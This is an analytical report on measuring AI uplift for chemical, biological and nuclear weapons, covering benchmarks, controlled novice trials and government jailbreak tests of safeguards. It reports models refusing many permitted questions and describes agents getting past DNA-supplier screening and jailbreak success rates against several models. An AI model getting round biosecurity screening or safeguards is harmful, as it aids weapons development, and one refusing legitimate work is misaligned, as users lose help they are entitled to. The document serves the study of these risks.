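### Why evaluators leave out refused questions

SecureBio's figures are refusal-corrected:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers / (questions asked − questions refused)

If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, its refusal-corrected score is 75%. Counting refusals as errors would give 60%, and a developer could then lower a model's measured danger just by training it to refuse more.

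The correction works well when a model refuses few questions, but if it refuses many, the ones it answers may be unrepresentative, perhaps easier or less alarming than the rest. In an earlier round of tests, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its sets. Both scored higher on the questions they answered than the new model SecureBio was assessing. If a model refuses 90% of a set and gets 80% of the remainder right, its score with no refusals could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The remedy is to test a helpful-only version or, if the developer won't supply one, to report the refusal rate next to the score.

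### DualChem

Chemistry needs its own tests, because a model that knows a lot of virology may or may not help with chemical production. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* notes that a pathogen can multiply by spreading from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases.

The main public test is DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026. It came out of a joint research agreement that Scale signed with the US centre in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Specialists from the centre and other parts of government advised on the test's scope and question categories.

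*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them before inclusion. Every question is dual-use, meaning the same answer could help with legitimate research or with building a weapon. Earlier safety benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

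Scale tested more than 30 frontier models on the DualChem questions. The models averaged about 50% and the best scored about 67%, so the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. According to Sehwag's summary, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. The summary gives no score for PhD chemists, which makes it hard to say how good 67% is.

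That is an uplift of 16 percentage points, measured only on written answers. If the unaided group had no web search, the figure overstates what a model adds for someone with internet access. The assisted group scored no higher than the average model does alone, and much lower than the best model. If they had one of the stronger models, they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

DualChem also covers judgement. Scale checked whether models recognised a question as dual-use, how severe they rated the risk, and whether they answered. Models often recognised the risk and still gave a substantive answer. On its own, this is not a serious fault, because students and working chemists routinely ask such questions, and a model that refused them all would be of little use for chemistry.

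It is more worrying that the models' refusals evidently did not depend on their own estimates of risk and benefit. Researchers expected a model to refuse when it estimated high risk and low benefit, and to answer when it estimated the reverse. "We actually don't see this dependency," Sehwag told FedScoop.

Teaching models to act on their severity estimates would not be enough, because those estimates agreed only weakly with the experts' and varied a good deal from case to case. A developer would have to improve the estimates and then make refusals depend on them. Governments should report DualChem's accuracy and refusal results separately, so that more refusals cannot hide the models' growing skill.

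### From questions to tasks

Question sets don't measure what models can do as agents with software tools and web search. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for testing agents in biology.

A benchmark should measure abilities that could help someone do serious harm, while revealing as little dangerous information as possible. It should test the model as an agent, with the tools a user would have. The tasks should cover a range of skills, and preferably the successive steps on one path to harm. Scoring should be objective and repeatable, ideally with a program that checks the finished work. The benchmark should be quick enough to run on every new model. It should also include a human baseline and describe precisely who took part and under what conditions.

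The principle about successive steps is the most ambitious because it is meant to produce an estimate for the whole path. A model that manages each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten about 35% of the time, if its failures are independent and nobody corrects them. A person who notices mistakes and tries again will do much better. No one has tests for every step, and Liu and colleagues say their three tasks don't cover them all.

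Those tasks are programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments to a specification, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task and excluded refusals from the scores. They withheld the prompt for the screening task. All the models beat the median expert wherever they gave enough answers to score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks on the robot task in every run. Models scored lowest on the screening task, which has no published method to follow, and the best score was 78%.

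Claude Opus 4.6 also has a perfect score for DNA design, but it refused more than half of the attempts. Liu and colleagues mark such results as low-confidence.

They also checked some of the work in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a robot to assemble harmless DNA, while a person supplied photographs, loaded the scripts and passed back error messages. All three experiments succeeded. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, perhaps because in simulation it didn't always check its own work. This is useful evidence that the robot task measures what it is meant to measure, though it comes from only three runs of one procedure.

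The human baseline is the weaker part of the comparison. Between nine and thirteen biologists attempted each task, with up to five hours to do it and $200 for finishing. They scored an average of 33% for DNA design, 22% for screening and 20% for the robot. They had to write code, whereas biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand, and some lost marks for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues accept that the format probably held their experts back, and they recommend letting people use their usual tools. This limitation affects the claim that the models outperform experts, but not the models' own scores.

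Tasks can saturate too, as the full marks for the robot task show. Newer tests are designed to leave more room for higher scores. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. Its score is a percentage of the original tool's performance, with no fixed maximum. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. On a harder version of the screening task, it scored 69.8%, a little below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

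OpenAI has gone further by using questions with unpublished answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results for it. A model is very unlikely to have seen these results in training, but 21 are too few for a precise score. OpenAI also reports Sequitur Research's simulation of several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms, but says it does not yet know what result would be concerning.

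### Nuclear and radiological weapons

There is no public equivalent of VCT or DualChem for nuclear or radiological weapons. WMDP left out these weapons, and UK AISI's trends report covers chemistry, biology and hacking.

Most of the testing that does take place is done inside the US government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic wrote in the safety reports for its 2025 models that it did no such testing itself and did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave the company only high-level findings and guidance, and no model's scores are public. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter that the two had developed to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

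OpenAI instead used unclassified sources to write the questions for its o1 model in 2024. It conceded that a thorough assessment would need government involvement.

American law is much of the reason so little is published about nuclear question sets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside government or out. A good answer key would therefore be classified, and most people at AI companies have no clearance to read one. Biologists, by contrast, publish most of what they know, and a virologist can write a hard question without permission. Detailed nuclear results could be sensitive too, because a list of the topics a model failed on would show which topics the testers thought important.

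Knowledge also matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. This argument is weaker for radiological weapons, but public tests of AI models on this subject are just as rare. A government benchmark on either subject would have to stay in classified systems, where few people could check the questions for mistakes.

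### What a score above the experts means

A written question gives the model a well-posed problem, which an attacker would have to work out alone. VCT supplies the necessary facts and a list of factors to consider. A beginner whose experiment has gone wrong doesn't know which details to report, and may not even notice that it has gone wrong. In this respect the score overstates how useful the model would be in practice. But VCT also stops after a single answer, a limit that Cai acknowledges, while a real user could ask many follow-up questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore treat it as an open question whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help novices do better than they would with the internet alone.

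Question sets also can't test whether an attacker has the manual skill, equipment, materials and money to make a weapon, or the patience to fail for months without attracting attention. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators say who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model removes, none of which can be learned from a question-set score.

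The test leaves out much of what makes a virologist valuable, such as noticing that something looks odd or deciding which problem is worth a month's work, so scores of 61% against 21.6% don't show that the model could stand in for a virologist. SecureBio's biologists used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no refusals. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, but that a human still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

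Turner reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. They gave deliberately vague prompts to a version without safeguards, looking for ideas that a malicious beginner might pursue. They judged the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. Two experts using one style of prompt can't show that the weakness is general, but the exercise tested an ability that VCT doesn't.

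Even success on a realistic task may be weak evidence of real-world risk. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards found a way past one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts and set a new high score. SecureBio noted that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use, which the score could not reflect.

High scores are still a concern because they show that a model has knowledge few people used to have and can apply it to a clearly stated problem. They also remove the reassurance that a low score can give. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it applied stricter protections to its most advanced model in 2025. The model's rising scores had not shown that it could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, but the company could no longer confidently rule this out.

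Experiments are needed to test whether AI models would actually help novices get further. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI models completed a set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial took place more than a year after models had outscored PhD biologists on UK AISI's questions.

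## Controlled trials of what people can do with a model's help

The trial of laboratory novices is one of a few experiments that measure uplift by testing what people can do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus one or more AI models. Both groups then attempt the same task, a harmless substitute for part of the work of making a weapon.

Researchers assign people at random because those who choose to use AI models may be keener or better with computers than those who don't, and might have done better even without a model. Random assignment evens out such differences when the groups are large. When they are small, a few unusually able people can still end up in the same group.

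### Odds ratios and confidence intervals

Take the earlier example of beginners, 20% of whom finished an exercise with a web search and 35% with a model as well. That uplift of 15 percentage points is also a risk ratio of 1.75, since 35% is 1.75 times 20%. Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing:

odds = p / (1 − p)

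odds ratio = (odds with the model) / (odds without the model)

The beginners' odds are about 0.54 with the model and 0.25 without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.15. An odds ratio makes an effect sound larger than the change in success rates does, especially when success is common. If a success rate rises from 80% to 95%, the odds ratio is 4.75, but only about 19% more people succeed.

A confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For both kinds of ratio, 1 means no effect, so an interval that runs from below 1 to above 1 leaves open whether the model helped or hindered people.

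### The first trials, in 2024

RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early trials at the start of 2024. Both tested planning and involved no laboratory work. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and specialists judged how viable the plans were. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the result as a ratio of 0.94, meaning the teams with a model did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only four to six teams in each condition, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

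OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half experts and half students, who worked on research questions related to creating a biological threat. The ratio was 1.15, again not significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as at most a mild uplift in accuracy. Neither result is much evidence about current models, but later trials have kept the comparison with internet access that the two studies established.

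### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies were short or included ten people or fewer. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger one between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

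The participants had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three represented the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training, a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to work out the rest without help from staff.

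The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the group with models. The second group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

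Four people with models managed this, and so did five with only the internet. The table gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
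| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The wide interval in the bottom row means that people with models may have been anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times as likely as the internet group to finish the core tasks. The difference in completion rates could be anywhere from 9.9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 6.9 in the model group's favour. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift on the full sequence unlikely, but it does not show that the models made no difference.

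The results look better for the models when the last four tasks are broken into steps. Of the 22 steps the researchers identified, 21 had a higher completion rate in the model group. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

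The model probably helped somewhat, but a lead on 21 of 22 steps overstates the evidence. The same people move from one step to the next, so a group that starts ahead will often stay ahead, and the steps are far from being 22 independent tests. The comparison among regular attenders excludes people who dropped out, which weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is perhaps the best single summary of the trial, but an analysis chosen afterwards is less trustworthy than one fixed in advance.

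### Larger gains at a desk

Trials in which people work only at a computer have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices answered expert question sets and did longer computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

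Both the study's abstract and the 2026 review describe the novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large gain, and the whole interval for the odds ratio is well above 1.

Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered most of the question sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, rather than being assigned at random. This design compares people with themselves, but ten is a small sample. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the computer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have been novices in biology but better than most people at using AI.

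On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, including this one, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices often had far longer.

On one virology design task, novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without them, so the models gave no advantage. Everyone had received the published paper describing the underlying system, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably left less for the models to add. The result is less reliable because the instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the relevant knowledge, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less.

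The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. Participants often checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. A novice who can't tell which answer is right may reject it. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, people using models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. This result is weaker evidence because a few participants had found some of the test's questions online.

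Safeguards seem to have caused the participants little trouble. According to the abstract, 89.6% of those with models reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses. The main text of the study has a narrower finding, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. People may run into a refusal and not mention it, and much of the material was ordinary biology that a safeguard should perhaps allow. The figure is a warning about safeguards in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeeded.

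UK AISI found a similar gain in a study where non-experts wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as feasible if it scored at least five out of ten on a marking scheme, and a lower score meant it lacked something essential.

The institute's report gives the odds ratio but not the two success rates or the number of participants. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%. The size of the effect is believable given Zhang and colleagues' result, but outsiders have little information to check it with.

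Anthropic has run trials in which people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues list the published ratios of scores with a model's help to scores without it. The ratio was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it was 2.1 in one trial, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 in another, which was not. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants in either Sonnet 3.7 trial. The same model can evidently look worrying or fairly harmless depending on the trial.

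### Why the gains did not carry over to the bench

The difference between the laboratory and desk results is too large for chance alone to explain. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

Part of the explanation is that a novice can complete a written task by copying out a good protocol from the model. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the protocol and notice when the cells look unhealthy or the sample has become contaminated. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching a procedure helped them more than reading about it.

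The shortfall came partly from gaps in the models' knowledge, not just from people's lack of hands-on skill. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes sterile technique and a practised eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models helped most clearly. The models gave no visible help with assembling DNA, where much of the work is choosing the right fragments and reagents, and they often proposed the wrong ones. People with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Newer models could fill these gaps even if users' lab skills did not improve.

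Poor use of the models probably also limited uplift. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though models can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models did better alone also suggests that people used them poorly. Training people to use the models better might therefore raise uplift without any change in the models.

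The evidence on whether heavier use helps is mixed. UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, the amount of use had no clear relationship to success at growing cells. Neither comparison was randomized, because participants chose how much to ask. Determined participants may ask more and succeed more, while participants who are stuck may also ask more. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some participants to several weeks of training with the models.

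The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so a moderate benefit was hard to see. The Active Site researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would take about 430 people in each group. Easier tasks or a longer trial would require fewer participants, because more of them would finish.

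The age of the models cannot explain the conflicting results, because Zhang and colleagues' participants used models of the same generation. But it does limit what can be concluded about the present from the laboratory result. Participants in the laboratory study got access to GPT-5 only in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

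The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The narrower range doesn't mean the estimates are accurate, but before the trial people had disagreed even about how far a novice could get without AI.

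### Trials of newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from one of the people who ran the original trial. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a biology question set, and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

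METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict the trials' results. Between trials, companies would continue to run benchmarks on each release. The plan depends on companies being able to strengthen a released model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. They can do that for a model they host, but not for one whose weights are already public.

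Newer evidence comes mainly from trials of planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The trial used a pre-release model and covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Participants had a little relevant education but were not specialists. For chemistry, for example, they needed at least one college course but could not have a degree in the subject.

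The trial measured two kinds of help, which the researchers call generative and revisionist uplift. For generative uplift, it compared the plans of a group that used the model from the start with those of people who had only the internet. For revisionist uplift, a second group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Some of their improvement may have come simply from returning to the plan. The trial did not measure how much, because the third group, which planned without the model, did not come back for a second day. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

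The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in plans made with the model as equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift (one both statistically significant and large enough to matter) only for radiological weapons. Almost no public question sets cover this subject, and a government that tested only biology and chemistry would have missed the uplift. The trial assessed written plans made with a model that did not yet have its final safeguards, so it does not show that a member of the public could carry out such an attack with the released product.

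Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in 2026, one on virology protocols and the other on planning a biological catastrophe. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's safety report, says that people using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed.

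The fall to 4.3 suggests real progress, but the errors had risen by one between Opus 4.5 and its successor. Either the newer Opus was worse at this task or differences of that size can arise by chance. Anthropic judged that a version of a later model, Mythos 5, without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Most trials of novices provide little evidence about such people, who may already have the laboratory skill the novices lacked and need a model only for advice.

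Governments can commission trials of this size. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that UK AISI commissioned, with 157 participants, between September 2025 and January 2026. But the trial tested hacking, which volunteers can practise on simulated networks without a biosafety laboratory.

### What a stand-in task has to show

No one can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial depends on a claim that its harmless task resembles the dangerous one. The Active Site tasks used real techniques on harmless materials, which is a strength. But the researchers left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA work, and did not ask participants to carry out the steps as one continuous project. An attacker would also have to do all this without attracting attention. The Amazon trial included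 acquiring materials and avoiding detection, but only on paper.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test how closely a stand-in task resembles a dangerous one. Researchers would describe each task by features such as how much expertise it takes, which subjects it draws on, how long it lasts and what tools it needs. Their example calculates a similarity score for any two tasks from 18 features. Before using a stand-in to draw conclusions about a dangerous task, researchers would first have to show that results on the stand-in predict people's performance on other tasks within a chosen range of similarity.

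The main text suggests that predictions should reach an R² above 0.25, meaning that the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. The threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which means explaining only about 6% of the variation. A government adopting the framework would have to choose between the two, and 6% seems too little for a decision about releasing a model.

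Researchers can check whether results on one harmless task predict results on another, but they cannot run the dangerous task to see whether the predictions hold there too. For that step they have to rely on the similarity score, which depends on which features people chose and how heavily they weighted each one. The framework is still better than asserting that a task is relevant, because others can see and dispute those choices.

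Vaccaro and colleagues call for trials to test the model alone, as well as people alone and people with a model. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything to its work or merely pass it on. This comparison revealed how much of the model's ability Zhang and colleagues' participants left unused.

Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = (performance with the model) / (performance without the model)

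If someone succeeds with the model and nobody does without it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning of a new capability. In a small trial, the warning could easily be false. If 2% of novices can do a task unaided, a group of 76 will have no successes about one time in five. Also reporting the difference in percentage points would make these cases easier to recognise.

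They also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. A researcher who finds no significant difference should then test whether the data rule out an uplift of that size. The Active Site result would pass this test for a fivefold increase but fail it for a doubling, because its interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift a government is prepared to accept.

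### What real misuse adds

Developers can see some of what real customers ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse, and the reports from 2024 and 2025 mostly concern fraud, hacking and covert influence campaigns. RAND notes that the first real cases of misuse in hacking have become public. No CBRN attack that depended on an AI model appears to be on the public record.

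The closest well-known case involved ordinary explosives. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If so, the man may have gained little from it. Misuse reports can show that people seek this kind of help, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot, but they rarely show what those people would have managed without it.

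The reports also cover only what a company detects on its own service and decides to publish. The developer has no record of what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Even when a record exists, nobody may recognise misuse in a series of innocent-looking questions.

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that AI models haven't increased the danger, even if the record is complete, because such attacks were rare before the models existed. If serious attacks happened once every ten years on average without models, and models doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years would fall only from about 74% to 55%.

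Preparing an attack can also take years, so people who began with a recent model's help might not have got far yet. And the lack of recorded attacks may be partly due to safeguards, in which case it is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody found a reliable way past them.

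## Fixed sets of harmful requests as a test of safeguards

The simplest way to find out whether a safeguard works is to ask for something it should block. Evaluators write a list of harmful requests, send them to the model and count the harmful answers:

compliance rate = harmful answers / requests sent

Government testers often give a model the same list of harmful requests twice, first in plain words and then with a known jailbreak added to each request. The test is inexpensive, and anyone who has the list can repeat it on a later model.

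### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, is the best-known government result of this kind. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of its 19 benchmarks measured performance, but for the jailbreak test, CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

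The way responses were graded is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but the gap was measured with only one well-known attack. Developers can train a model to resist a jailbreak once it has circulated, so the 8% may partly reflect American companies' training against public attacks, and a new attack might have worked much better.

The comparison may also have been uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through the developers' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other three are not public. The 94% therefore describes DeepSeek's weights without any filters that its own chatbot app may add. This is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the weights too.

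Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the government has such a strong interest in the result, it would help if another country's institute repeated the test.

### Choices that change the score

CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how much refusal rates depend on the choice of requests. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks on known flaws in browser software. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, which had no openly malicious framing.

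A government using only the first list, of openly malicious requests, would have thought the model's hacking safeguards fairly good. The second list is closer to what safeguards face in practice, because real attackers have no reason to state their intentions. But security researchers do the same work legitimately, so it is harder to say when a model should refuse. It is clearer that a model should refuse openly malicious requests, though these may mainly test whether it notices malicious wording.

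Thirty requests is also a small number. If a model answers none of them, its true compliance rate on requests of that type could still be nearly 10%.

Evaluators must decide whether a useless answer counts as a breach. CAISI uses AI graders to judge whether the model fully complied, and separately uses a checklist for each question to measure how much relevant detail the answer contains. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so a tester who counted only compliance could record a successful jailbreak even when the attacker got a vaguer answer than the model would have given without it.

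CAISI's biology safeguard test scores how detailed a model's answers are but does not assess their accuracy, so a model could score badly by giving long, confident and wrong answers. That is acceptable in a test of whether safeguards block dangerous requests, but it means the score does not measure uplift.

The FORTRESS benchmark gives partial marks for harm. Scale AI's *Fortress* explains that experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful request, asking whether the answer contains particular information that someone could act on. Three AI models vote on each question, and an answer's harm score is the percentage of questions that get at least two yes votes. The tested model's risk score is its average harm score over all requests.

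Because the risk score is an average, a model that scores 20 may give complete help with one request in five, or a fifth of the necessary information every time. The difference matters for weapons, since one complete answer may be useful to an attacker even if fragments are not. Publishing the spread of harm scores as well as the average would distinguish the two cases.

The number of tries can change the result more than anything else. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. If each jailbreak worked on 3% of requests, independently of the others, the average success rate would be 3%, but someone who tried all 30 on the same request would succeed about 60% of the time. The best single jailbreak would usually score a little above 3% by luck. CAISI describes correcting for this effect of luck in a related test of whether outsiders can hijack an AI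 agent, where it used separate sets for tuning and scoring, but it describes no such correction for its safeguard tests.

### What CAISI has measured since

CAISI has not tested safeguards in all its evaluations of Chinese models. In December 2025, it published results on the ability and political censorship of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost. Neither included a jailbreak test, so CAISI did not show whether DeepSeek had improved on the 94%.

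The much fuller July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 included a private set of sensitive biology questions as well as hacking tests. GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own computer. People could misuse the open-weight models at least as easily as these results suggest, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

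In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 that month, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, which gave no compliance rate. In September, CAISI assessed the hacking ability of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and knows its own defences well, so an outside tester would be a better source for the comparison. The figures also can't be compared with the 94% for DeepSeek to show a trend, because the requests and attacks were different.

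### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Since a model could pass by refusing everything, evaluators also send harmless requests and count how many it refuses.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology requests by how dangerous the answers would be. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

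| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse all general users |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse the public, but help verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Always answer |

The third set contains harmless questions, some about ordinary biology and some about risky subjects. Those about risky subjects are the most useful for measuring over-refusal, because even a crude safeguard is unlikely to block a question about photosynthesis.

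The benchmark combines the first two sets into a single refusal score, which suits a chatbot for the public. A service for verified researchers would score poorly even if it did exactly what Marshall and colleagues recommend. It would refuse every prompt in the first set and answer every one in the second, for a refusal score of only 63%. A government would need to report the two sets separately or say which users it has in mind.

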